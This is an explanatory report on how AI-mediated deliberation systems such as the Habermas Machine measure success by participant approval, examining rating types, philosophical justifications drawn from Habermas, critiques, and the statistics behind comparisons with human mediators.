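# Participant approval as a measure of success in AI-mediated deliberation

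## What AI-mediated deliberation is and how participants are asked to approve

AI-mediated deliberation is the use of AI systems to help a group of people arrive at statements, principles or values that its members can jointly support. In deliberation, people exchange reasons before they make a judgement together. Juries do this, as do citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence on a public question and debate it before making recommendations. According to the theory of deliberative democracy, as Palomo Hernández (2025) summarises it in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a community's collective decisions must rest on public argument and reasoning among free and equal citizens. A vote alone does not meet this requirement, because people can vote without defending their opinions.

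In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish two schools of thought about public input. Social choice theory studies rules for combining people's preferences into one result. Deliberative theory arose in reaction to such mechanical methods and emphasizes discussion. The systems in this report use elements of both. They collect opinions, rules or values from people in ordinary language, then choose an output by votes, rankings or scores.

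A mediator is the person or AI system that reads group members' opinions and writes the group statement, a short text meant to express what the members can jointly support. Human mediators sometimes caucus, which means they meet each party in private and then propose something everyone might accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI system modeled on this method. Participants send their opinions only to the mediator, and each receives a draft that draws on everyone's opinions.

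The AI mediator does only a small part of what a good chair does. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) places gathering opinions and managing live discussion outside the mediator's role. The mediator also doesn't teach participants about the issue. An example system card in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the same system as a tool for finding common ground among people who are already informed. Palomo Hernández objects that such a design reduces participants to producing and evaluating opinions. The objection is fair if deliberation requires people to answer each other directly. Participants do see other people's reasons, but only in summary, and they can reply only to the summary.

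### Three systems

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Participants, usually five to a group, each write a short paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate group statements. A reward model, trained to predict how much people will favour a text, estimates how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks which ones to show the group. The members rate and rank these, then criticise the winner in writing. They then judge a revised set, and the process ends with one paragraph written in the group's name.

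The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created Collective Constitutional AI. About a thousand US adults proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for large-scale consultation. Each had to cast at least 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a rule. No mediator drafted a common text. The researchers kept the rules that drew support across different opinion groups, merged near-duplicates and reworded the resulting list as instructions to a model. The process produced a "constitution", a list of written principles, and a language model trained to follow it.

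Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) of the Meaning Alignment Institute tried moral graph elicitation with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Each participant picks a hard question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. A chatbot then interviews the participant about what deserves attention in answering it, and turns the interview into a values card, a short description of what that person attends to when choosing well in such a situation. Participants then judge whether some cards are wiser than others, and the moral graph records these judgements and the contexts they apply to.

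These systems ask participants to approve quite different things. Members of a Habermas Machine group judge a finished paragraph that a machine wrote. Polis voters judge single sentences, mostly written by other participants, before any constitution exists, so their votes show support for those sentences, not for the edited list or the trained model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording the sentences all affect how far the principles represent the public. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their survey asked about the graph, not about the behaviour of a model aligned with it.

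### The questions behind the word "approval"

Approval, in this report, is the general word for any favourable response by participants to an output, whether a rating, a ranking, a vote or a survey answer. One word for all of these is convenient, and it hides a good deal. Suppose that a group of five has discussed the voting age, and that the mediator returns this invented statement:

> We agree that 16- and 17-year-olds who work and pay tax have a fair claim to a say in how the country is run. Some of us doubt that most people of that age are ready to vote. We would therefore lower the voting age to 16 for local elections first, and look at the results before extending the change to general elections.

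Ruth, a retired teacher in the group, came in wanting to keep the age at 18 and still does.

The Habermas Machine's participants give a statement an endorsement rating by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ruth picks "somewhat disagree" because she would not lower the voting age for any election. Polis participants answer nearly the same question, but they vote on one short proposal at a time and choose only "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". If Ruth voted on the statement one sentence at a time, she would agree with the second sentence and disagree with the third. When she rates the whole paragraph, she has to weigh those reactions against each other, and her rating does not show how she did so.

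**Is it well argued?** Participants in the Habermas Machine studies also rate the statement's quality, and are meant to set their own opinion aside when they do. Ruth rates it highly because it gives a reason for the change, admits the main worry and proposes a way of finding out whether that worry is justified. Her neighbour Dev, who has wanted votes at 16 for years, gives the opposite ratings. He strongly agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is poor, because paying tax proves very little when even an eight-year-old pays VAT on sweets. The instruction to ignore one's own opinion is probably hard to follow, but the agreement and quality ratings can still differ in either direction.

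**Which do I prefer?** Answers to comparative questions don't show whether a participant agrees or disagrees with a statement. Suppose a rival draft demands votes at 16 in every election at once. Ruth ranks the gradual version first even though she disagrees with it. Dev might like both drafts but would still have to rank one second. Tessler and colleagues collected two kinds of comparison. Participants ranked the candidate statements by how far they agreed with each, and at the end of a round they chose between the statement that won before the criticisms and the one that won after them. A win shows that participants preferred a statement to the alternatives on offer, but the endorsement ratings are a better guide to how much they liked it.

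**Does it represent me?** Ruth could fairly answer yes, because the statement's second sentence records her doubt about the readiness of 16-year-olds, or no, because she would not sign the recommendation. Anyone who asks this question needs to say which sense they mean. In the moral graph study, the corresponding survey item was whether the values participants had submitted and voted for expressed what they care about. That item concerns a person's own contributions, so someone could answer yes while disliking what the group made of them. The Habermas Machine team asked third-party raters, people outside the group, whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions and included the minority view. Their answers are useful but do not count as participant approval.

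**Was the process fair?** Ruth is satisfied that it was. Everyone wrote an opinion, every ranking had equal weight, and she had the chance to criticise the draft. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still be happy with the results of a fair procedure, as Ruth is. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish input legitimacy from output legitimacy. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe that it took input from an appropriate group and counted it properly. It has output legitimacy if, among other things, its results look like good compromises and compare well with those of other known processes. The fairness question that Klingefjord and colleagues asked is more about output legitimacy. They showed each participant their value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one less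 wise, and asked whether its position was fair.

**Which value is wiser?** This question is the least directly about the statement. For Klingefjord and colleagues, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second there. That can happen because the wiser value clarifies what was really important in the other, or because it balances the other against further concerns. Participants read a short story written by a language model about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other, then say whether that person became wiser (yes, no or not sure).

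In a hypothetical example, one card is about attending to whether a young person knows enough to decide, and another is about attending to chances for the young person to practise deciding with help at hand. Ruth, who has spent thirty years in classrooms, says that someone who moved from the first to the second became wiser. She still opposes votes at 16. She thinks the wiser value supports school councils, where mistakes do less harm.

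Ruth therefore approves if approval is measured by her quality rating, her ranking or her opinion of the process, but not if it is measured by her endorsement rating, although nothing about her changed between the questions. Her answers also don't show whether the discussion changed her position, which is why participants in the Habermas Machine studies gave their position on the issue before and after the session. Nor do they show whether she could find out how the mediator had used her words. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that critics of the Habermas Machine repeatedly argue that endorsement alone is an insufficient measure of deliberative quality, because participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

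### Three explanations of a high score

Most members might rate a group statement highly, on whichever question the designers chose, for at least three reasons.

The most flattering explanation for high approval is better reasoning. The mediator gathers considerations that no single member had put together, answers the objections, and produces a text that participants approve of because they can see that it is well founded. A high score would then be evidence of what deliberation is supposed to achieve. Tessler and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, include in deliberative quality whether people give reasons, whether the opinions within a group end up consistent with one another, and whether the discussion rests on trustworthy information. They also say that the original design of the Habermas Machine set this dimension aside in favour of aggregating opinions fairly. If the machine's statements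 are better reasoned, that is a by-product, because its designers built it to win endorsement.

A statement that participants merely accept would also score highly. Accepting a statement means being willing to let it stand for the group's purposes without necessarily believing all of it. Tessler and colleagues raise the possibility that users may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", and not because it entirely matches their view. A statement can also be acceptable because it contains very little to object to, and the 2026 paper warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements. A compromise that each side has thought about and can live with is much more valuable than a platitude, but participants could "somewhat agree" with either.

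Readers may also approve of a statement partly because of its wording, since language models write smooth, orderly prose. Psychologists call the ease of reading a text its processing fluency, and it can affect how true or how good the text seems. A longer statement can also look more thorough, so Tessler and colleagues reran their comparisons with length held constant. An even-handed tone is harder to isolate than length, partly because a fair-minded argument would normally have one anyway.

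All of these explanations can be partly true of the same score. The second sentence of the invented statement, about doubts, could win approval in any of these ways. Dev may take it as a reason to start with local elections. Ruth may take it as a sign that her side got a hearing, which is enough for her to let the statement pass. A third member, tired after an hour's session, may just find that the paragraph reads well. The mixture can also vary with the question. A quality rating encourages people to think about reasons, and a fairness question encourages them to think about whether they can live with the result, though good prose could raise the answers to both.

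## Why designers treat approval as success

Teams that build AI mediators ask participants to judge the output because there is no reference text to compare it with. A translation program can be tested against professional translations, but a paragraph about the voting age has no equivalent. Tessler and colleagues made participant approval part of the design in 2024, when they built the Habermas Machine "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings". Designers can defend using approval as the measure of success in several ways, but these defences don't all support the same kind of approval.

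### The arguments for approval

One argument starts from the lack of an answer key:

1. Scoring a system's output requires a standard.
2. On questions of value, people have no standard of correct answers that they all accept.
3. The members of a group can at least say whether they accept the output.
4. Therefore, designers should score the output by the members' approval.

Some answers to questions like the voting age may be better than others, even though people lack an agreed standard for judging them. Klingefjord and colleagues quote Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, who defines values as facts about what is good or bad. If he is right, a group could unanimously approve a mistake. Much of a statement on votes at 16 also isn't about values. It might be wrong about how turnout changed in places that lowered the voting age, and members who didn't know the figures could approve it anyway.

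The argument also leaves out standards that can be applied without knowing the correct answer. A reader can check whether a statement contradicts itself or ignores an objection that somebody raised. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, hold that people can recognise a move from one value to another as a gain in wisdom without first agreeing on an ultimate rule, such as maximising pleasure. On this view, designers who don't have a correct answer to check against should ask participants careful comparative questions instead of just asking whether they like the text.

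Klingefjord and colleagues also give a political argument. Small teams inside companies currently decide how chatbots behave, although a chatbot may talk to hundreds of millions of people. The people a model affects ought to recognise and endorse the values that shape it, and Klingefjord and colleagues call values that meet this standard "legitimate". High approval would then be direct evidence of legitimacy.

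The people who approve the result are not the people it affects. The moral graph study, for example, surveyed only Americans. Generalising from them to everyone else requires what *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls the microcosm hypothesis, the assumption that a small but representative sample can stand for a population. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary poll, because answering a few questions changes people very little. But a participant in the moral graph study has talked to a chatbot about her values and compared other people's. She may recognise the result as hers partly because she helped to make it. Someone who sees only the finished graph has done none of this. At best, the sample's approval shows what outsiders would say if they had taken part.

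Legitimacy is only one of six criteria that Klingefjord and colleagues set. They also want values that give a model detailed guidance, carry over to new situations, improve as more people contribute, resist manipulation and are open to audit. They reject choosing values by popularity alone, because that would favour average opinion over the people who have learned the most. They also warn against "values" that bridge differences by being vague, though these might win high approval.

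Gabriel's fairness argument, which Huang and colleagues cite in support of Collective Constitutional AI, changes what people are supposed to approve of. People will continue to disagree about morality, but an AI system that serves all of them has to follow some principles. If its designers choose the principles they believe to be true, they impose their morality on everyone who disagrees. They should therefore look for principles that people with different moral views widely consider fair.

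This is probably the most persuasive argument, but it supports asking participants whether the process was fair, not whether they personally agree with the result. Ruth disagrees with the invented statement but thinks the process was fair, so she counts as a success by Gabriel's standard and as a partial failure on the endorsement scale.

Participants also judge fairness without seeing much of how the system works. Designers don't ask them which rule should combine members' predicted preferences. Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that designers can change this rule, for example to amplify a minority. For a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, researchers tried rules ranging from a utilitarian one, which weighs everyone's preferences equally, to one named after the philosopher John Rawls, which considers only the most dissenting member. People could defend either as fair,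 and the two could pick different winners from the same drafts. The Habermas Machine itself combines rankings, and Tessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can directly weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's. Palomo Hernández's description of its conception of fairness as utilitarian therefore fits the predecessor better.

Designers can also appeal to what participants know about themselves. Ruth knows what she meant by her opinion, while an outsider has only the paragraph she wrote, so she should be the best judge of whether the group statement represents her. This argument works well for misstatements. If the mediator had written that some members think teenagers are lazy, Ruth would know that she had never said so.

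Ruth's approval is a less reliable guide to how much weight a statement gives each view, because this depends on what the other four members wrote, and she has not read their opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion, but that its revised statements tended to over-weight the minority. Finding such a pattern requires access to every opinion, which researchers can have but participants don't. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes removing one person's contribution and regenerating the relevant clause to see what changes, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Ruth's authority about her own opinion is also limited. Revel and Pénigaud emphasise that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences, so her view at the end of a session may have been influenced by the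 draft she has just read.

Approval is also convenient to measure. Ratings take seconds to give, participants are already at their screens, and designers can use the answers to train the next version of the system. Tessler and colleagues trained the reward model on participants' rankings, and the model that writes the drafts on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. Political theorists couldn't supply expert judgements that quickly. But convenience doesn't show that approval measures anything important, so this argument needs support from one of the others. Training on approval also means that designers who treat approval as success are testing the system on the same signal they trained it to increase.

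### What people would accept under ideal conditions

These arguments concern approval that people actually give. The Habermas Machine's namesake had a more demanding standard.

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and sociologist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* dates the start of his mature thought to *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains the theory of language behind that work. Anyone who says something to another person implicitly claims that it is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they are sincere. They also implicitly guarantee that they could give good reasons if asked, and the hearer is free to answer yes or no. Coordinating in this way is called communicative action. In strategic action, a person tries to influence others to achieve their own ends.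 The hearer may say yes in either case, but the yes rests on reasons the speaker has openly offered only in communicative action.

Habermas (1998) applied this idea to morality by revising Kant. Kant tacitly assumed that each of us can work out alone which norms are acceptable, by imagining ourselves in everyone else's situation. Habermas objected that people with very different lives and traditions can't rely on imagination. They need to communicate under conditions that let each person test a norm from within their own understanding of themselves and the world. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes the resulting view: valid norms are those to which everyone affected could agree as participants in rational discourse. Habermas called the conditions for such discourse the "ideal speech situation". EBSCO's *Habermas and Communicative Actions* describes it as a setting in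 which people take part freely and equally, and the strongest argument prevails without coercion.

The principle is about whether people "could" agree under ideal conditions. This can differ in either direction from whether a particular group agrees on a particular day. Five people might agree to lower the voting age because none of them has heard the best objection. Or Ruth might reject a good proposal because she misremembers a news report, and change her mind once somebody corrects her.

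In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) sets two conditions that a democratic procedure must meet before people can assume that its results are rationally acceptable. It must include everyone the decision might affect, as equal participants. The discussion before the decision must also cover, as far as possible, all the relevant topics, information and proposals, with arguments for and against. Habermas calls the supposition that a discussion did this "falsifiable", so we can check whether a particular discussion did.

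In the Habermas Machine studies, one round on a single question took about 15 minutes, from the first opinion to the final choice. A rating from such a session is good evidence of what the participant would accept under Habermas's conditions only if several assumptions hold.

The group would already need to have the relevant information, since the mediator does not supply it. If nobody in Ruth's group knows how voting at 16 has worked elsewhere, the statement will probably not mention it. Someone would also need to present the case of the people affected, which is harder in a group with no 16-year-olds.

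Objections would need answers. The design does fairly well here, because members can object in writing and the mediator has to produce new drafts. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements got more approval, even after controlling for members' extra time and effort. But Ruth can't ask Dev, the neighbour who supports votes at 16, what he meant, and Dev doesn't have to defend his claim to her.

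Members would also need to approve because of the reasons in the statement. The reward model's predictions take no account of why a member favours a draft. In this respect, the selection is closer to strategic action than to communicative action, because a draft wins on its expected effect on readers. Ruth's rating doesn't show whether she has good reasons for her answer. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy and ethics of technology, also warns in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who believe an AI system is neutral may examine its statements less critically.

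Finally, the rating would have to be one that Ruth would keep after more time and more objections. If she would change it after another hour, it is weak evidence of her considered view.

A session that falls short of the ideal can still produce useful evidence if high ratings are much more common for statements that would survive a fuller discussion than for statements that would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all statements would survive, that 80% of these get high ratings, and that 60% of the others do too. A high rating then raises the chance that a statement would survive from 50% to only about 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). If only 20% of the others got high ratings, the chance would rise to 80%. We can't tell from the ratings alone which case we are in. To find out, someone would have to give groups more time and information and see which statements still won support.

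The deliberative poll, an established method introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, comes close to this. A representative sample answers questions, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and then answers again. Revel and Pénigaud explain that the aim is to discover what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. A deliberative poll still restricts people to options that somebody else chose, and its discussions aren't ideal. But if group statements that people approved after 15 minutes also did well after a process like this, designers would have a much better case for relying on the quick ratings.

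### Objections to aiming at agreement

Some critics think designers would be making a mistake even if their ratings were good evidence of considered agreement. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that the Habermas Machine misuses Habermas. Its designers take him to have predicted agreement, but the two critics read him as treating consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, rather than as the goal of deliberation.

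Habermas's 2022 essay supports their view of the goal. He judges public debate by the quality of the contributions and describes consensus as "in any case unattainable". He thinks people learn from each other only if they are free to contradict each other. He requires consensus only on the constitutional principles that allow people to go on disagreeing peacefully. Palomo Hernández argues that deliberation requires participants to be open to agreement but not to reach it. He complains that a session with the Habermas Machine can't end with members discovering that their positions are irreconcilable.

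The designers' reading of Habermas is partly defensible. He also wrote that "reaching understanding is the inherent telos of human speech", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes communicative action as oriented towards consensus. Reaching understanding is not obviously the same as agreeing on a policy, but one worry about Habermas's theory is that he conflates the two, which makes the designers' reading understandable. His remark that consensus is unattainable is also about public debate across a whole society, where people don't usually make binding decisions. A group of five who have agreed to draft a paragraph are in a different position. Still, Habermas doesn't expect unanimity even in parliaments and courts, where he presumes only that majority decisions are more or less rationally acceptable.

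Palomo Hernández's complaint about irreconcilable positions is too strong as a claim about what the system can do. The Habermas Machine always produces a paragraph, but that paragraph can describe a disagreement, and members can give it a low rating. Their ratings are one of the few ways a failure to agree could show up. The complaint works much better as a criticism of how designers use the ratings. Suppose Ruth and Dev discover that they disagree about what voting is for, and that no compromise on the voting age will settle this. They have learned something important about each other, but the system's score goes down. If designers measure success only by approval, they may judge the most informative sessions to be the worst.

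The philosopher Alessandro Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about what an AI "generator of consensus" would produce. He asks what kind of agreement it would be, how morally inclusive it would be and what idea of rationality it would assume. A higher approval score would not settle these questions, because people can approve of an agreement without knowing whom it left out.

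Sætra objects that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement but not respect, trust or empathy between participants. Researchers could measure these too, for example by asking Ruth before and after the session what she thinks of people who want votes at 16, but they would then be accepting that approval is not enough. The Habermas Machine may also do poorly on such measures if Sætra is right that respect and empathy develop through the friction of dealing directly with other people, because the system keeps its participants apart.

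Oleart and Palomo Hernández object more broadly that these systems depoliticise democracy by treating political conflict as a technical problem and citizens as separate individuals, leaving out the parties, unions and movements through which people gain power. In 2023 they observed and assisted a European Citizens' Panel on virtual worlds, where the organisers gave participants goggles to meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission. This created new obstacles for older and less technical participants, and the group did nearly all the work of the online session by ordinary video call. They considered the final recommendations very friendly to business, and they fear that technology companies will similarly use deliberation products to improve their image.

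Palomo Hernández finds a related problem in the choice of questions. In the Habermas Machine studies, a language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. Participants could therefore approve an answer to a question they had no say in choosing. He concedes that this was a feature of the experiments, and that a group could use the system on a question of its own.

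Much of the depoliticisation objection applies equally to citizens' assemblies that use no AI, which Oleart and Palomo Hernández also criticise. Its force also depends on who uses the system. A tenants' union could use an AI mediator to work out a common position before it negotiates with a landlord, and this would help a collective actor instead of replacing one. The objection is compatible with five people liking the paragraph they say they like, but it gives us a reason not to call the result a democratic success on the basis of their approval, which doesn't show that anyone with power will listen to them.

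Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to find it. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. Such a machine would make sense only if the people's will already existed and just had to be calculated. Polls, votes and AI summaries can give only "reasonable representations" of that will, which respond to real changes in what people want but are also interpretations and can be wrong.

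Revel and Pénigaud suggest two criteria for a good representation. The mirror criterion is that people should be able to recognise themselves in it, and the reflective criterion is that they should have considered their own aspirations among other people's conflicting values. Approval is reasonable evidence that a statement meets the mirror criterion but much weaker evidence of reflection, which Revel and Pénigaud think most existing tools do little to encourage. They recommend treating the tools' outputs as compasses that suggest directions, and they warn strongly against using them to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact.

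A group of five is not a nation, and its members have definite opinions that a mediator can report well or badly. But the group statement does more than report those opinions. It is a position the group may not have held until the mediator wrote it down, so a high rating shows that the members are willing to adopt it, not that the mediator discovered what they already jointly wanted.

The DeepMind researchers' 2026 description of their system is closer to this view than their critics suggest. Tessler and colleagues describe group statements as texts for the members' approval, and the organisers can continue the rounds of criticism and revision for as long as they choose. On this description, a statement is a proposal for further discussion, not a binding decision. A poor proposal does little harm because the group can reject it. Approval is a sensible measure of a proposal because it shows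 whether members think the draft is worth taking further.

But the same paper opens with a case in which lives depended on the outcome. In the early 2000s, critics in the United States argued that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula that weighs ten variables replaced it. The process took 20 years, and Tessler and colleagues invite readers to imagine getting guidance from public deliberation much faster. A patient on the waiting list is subject to such a formula whether or not she took part in the consultation. If a health authority adopted an AI-written group statement as its policy, the participants' approval would no longer be enough to justify it. The authority would also need to show the patient that the reasons were good and that the discussion had taken account of people like her.

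## The Habermas Machine's ratings and its comparison with human mediators

The most often repeated finding about AI mediation is that participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues reported it in 2024, based on one experiment in a much larger set of studies. How much it shows depends on what participants judged and who the human mediators were.

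### A round from the participant's side

Ruth's group spends about 15 minutes on a question. In the full procedure, she does the following:

1. She reads the question as a flat claim, such as "We should lower the voting age to 16", and says how far she agrees.
2. She writes her opinion, with reasons, in three to ten sentences.
3. She reads the candidate group statements, gives each one an endorsement rating and a quality rating, and ranks them.
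4. She reads the statement that won the group's ranking and writes a criticism of it.
5. She rates and ranks the revised statements.
6. She chooses between the winner from before the criticisms and the winner from after them.
7. She gives her position on the original claim again.

Only steps 3, 5 and 6 measure approval of a text. Her answers in steps 1 and 7 are about the voting age itself, and they could stay the same even if she loved the statement.

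Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe how participants rated statements from the Habermas Machine's predecessor. Participants had five minutes to write an opinion. The researchers asked them not to consult outside sources and disabled pasting, so they judged the statements using what they already knew. Each statement then appeared below the participant's own opinion, with separate menus for rating agreement and quality. Seeing their own words would make it easier for participants to notice that a statement had misreported them, but it might also encourage them to look mainly for their own points and pay less attention to whether the statement is coherent.

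In 2022, participants had to rate "general writing quality", regardless of whether they agreed with the statement. According to their instructions, a good statement should be "clear, coherent, and should justify its stated position on the question". A participant could find a statement clear but think it fails to justify its position, and would still have to give it a single rating. If the 2024 participants had similar instructions, their quality ratings mix opinions about the prose with opinions about the argument.

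The ratings are also noisy. Bakker and colleagues showed participants every statement twice, in a new random order the second time, and checked whether the two ratings matched. They measured consistency with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no more than chance would produce. They kept the participants who scored at least 0.6, which in the evaluation data was 1,164 of 1,687 people (69%). The other 31% gave noticeably different ratings to the same texts within a single sitting. Some of them probably weren't paying attention, and others may not have had a settled view. Removing them makes sense for comparing two systems, but the remaining scores describe only the more consistent participants.

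Tessler and colleagues combine the rankings by the Schulze method to find the group's winner. For each pair of statements, they count how many members ranked one above the other, and a statement that beats every rival wins. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strength of the chains of majorities that connect the statements. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, the researchers chose this method partly because it resists strategic voting and partly because adding near-copies of a statement doesn't change the result. The second property is useful because drafts from one language model may differ by only a few words.

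A ranking always produces a winner, so only the endorsement ratings show whether a group found something to agree on. In 2022, about half of the rounds began with every member already on the same side. In 40.8% of the remaining rounds, the predecessor produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. That is quite impressive without any criticism or revision, but in most of the divided rounds, no statement had the whole group's agreement.

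### One AI statement against one human statement

Bakker and colleagues made an early comparison between a model's statements and opinions written by participants, not mediators. In groups of four, each participant rated three statements from the model and the opinions of the other three members. A participant's average rating was higher for the model's statements 78% of the time. When the researchers compared each participant's favourite model statement with their favourite human opinion, the model's statement was rated higher 65% of the time. On topics far from those in the model's training, this figure fell to 59.5%.

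The human writers in that study each wrote a personal opinion, and nobody had asked them to write something the rest of the group would like. If Dev writes a paragraph demanding that the voting age be lowered to 16 and Ruth disagrees, she will probably prefer almost any compromise to it.

Tessler and colleagues set a much harder test in 2024. They recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six, so a few groups must have been short. One member of each group was paid to mediate. The others wrote their opinions, the mediator read them and wrote a group statement, and the Habermas Machine wrote another. The members then judged the two statements, and mediators earned a bonus if the group preferred theirs.

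The bonus matters because it gave the human mediators the same goal as the machine, which the researchers had trained on ratings and rankings from earlier participants. Colin had a reason to write whatever he thought the others would like. If the researchers had paid him only for his time, he might have written an accurate summary without trying to win the others' approval.

Participants preferred the AI's statement to the amateur human mediator's in 56% of comparisons. If five group members each had a 56% chance of preferring the AI's statement, and decided independently, a majority would prefer it in about 61% of groups and the human's in about 39%. These figures are a rough guide, because members of a real group read the same two texts and so their preferences aren't independent.

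Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* correctly describes the 56% as a share of cases. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes it as a share of participants, which is a different claim. A participant might prefer the AI's statement on the voting age and the human mediator's on speed limits. She would then count toward both the AI's share and the human mediator's, and we couldn't describe her as someone who prefers AI mediators.

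The ratings favoured the AI too, with an odds ratio of 1.36 for endorsement and 1.54 for quality. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 1.36 means that the odds of a favourable rating were 1.36 times as high for the AI's statements. It does not mean that 36% more people agreed with them. The effect on the number of people depends on how many already liked the human mediator's statement, as these invented starting points show:

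| Favourable ratings for the human statement | Favourable endorsement ratings for the AI (odds ratio 1.36) | Favourable quality ratings for the AI (odds ratio 1.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 61% |
| 70% | 76% | 78% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% |

Calling a rating "favourable" requires a cut-off on the seven-step scale, and the usual statistical model for such scales assumes the same odds ratio at every cut-off.

 

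The advantage is small whichever of these starting points is used, and a single group would have trouble noticing it. It could still matter across thousands of groups, especially since the machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

The estimate for quality (1.54) is larger than the one for endorsement (1.36), but the gap could be partly or wholly due to chance. Both estimates are uncertain, and Tessler and colleagues report no test of the difference in the main text of their article, so the gap doesn't establish that the AI was better at writing than at finding positions people shared. Participants may also use one scale as a stand-in for the other. Bakker and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, when they said they didn't know exactly why people preferred their model's statements.

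Length doesn't fully explain participants' preference for the AI's statements. These averaged 125.9 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, but the AI kept an advantage when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

Controlling for length can remove some of the credit the AI deserves. Suppose its statement is longer than Colin's because it includes Ruth's doubt about whether 16-year-olds are ready, which Colin left out. The extra length then makes the AI's statement more complete. Controlling for length also doesn't establish whether participants liked what the AI proposed or how it expressed it, since two statements of 110 words can still differ in grammar, order and tone.

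### What outside readers noticed

Tessler and colleagues also asked 155 third-party raters to compare the statements. Unlike the participants, these raters could not look for their own opinions in the text. They judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at conveying the majority's view than the human mediators' statements, and saw less of the writer's own opinion in them. The ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, how well they included the minority's view, or how polarising they were.

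The outside raters' judgments suggest that the participants' preference had some basis that outsiders could see, and that the machine didn't win only by flattering the five people in the group. But its advantages were mostly in the quality of its writing. On the questions closest to a mediator's duty to the people who disagree, the raters found no clear difference between the machine and the amateur human mediators.

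The summary published with the article nevertheless attributes higher "perceived fairness" to the AI's statements. The result on the writer's own opinion gives this some support, since a mediator who pushes a personal view is being unfair. Responses to the direct question about a fair summary don't support it, because they showed no significant difference, though a study with 155 raters could have missed a small gap in either direction. It would have been more accurate to say that the AI's statements seemed less partisan and about as fair.

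The abstract also makes the evidence look broader than it is. It attributes the preference to "Participants (N = 5734)" and adds that they rated the AI's statements as more informative, clear and unbiased. The whole research programme had 5,734 participants, but only 439 of them were involved in the comparison with human mediators, and the more detailed judgements came from the third-party raters. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) repeats the claim about fairness and describes all 5,734 as a representative sample of UK residents, but the demographically representative group was a separate virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people.

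Palomo Hernández objects to the designers' further claim that the machine can "overcome the potential for mediator bias", arguing that people don't agree about what bias is. The ratings show why this matters, since a statement can be free of its writer's opinion and still give too little space to the minority. A slant may also be harder to spot when no person has visibly written the statement. If Colin is obviously keen on votes at 16, Ruth can allow for that when she reads his draft, but she has no comparable way to allow for a language model's leanings.

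The experiment also had no critique phase, the stage at which the machine's fairness is most in doubt, because the Habermas Machine tended to over-weight minority views only after critiques. Colin never had the chance to revise his statement, so we don't know whether he would have made the same mistake, or whether his second draft would have closed the gap.

### What the human mediators could and couldn't do

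The human mediators were trained amateurs. The LessWrong explainer calls them "untrained" and says they came from the same pool as the other participants. The two descriptions can both be true if the mediators were prepared for this task but had no experience of mediation. Either way, the 44% is not a professional mediator's score.

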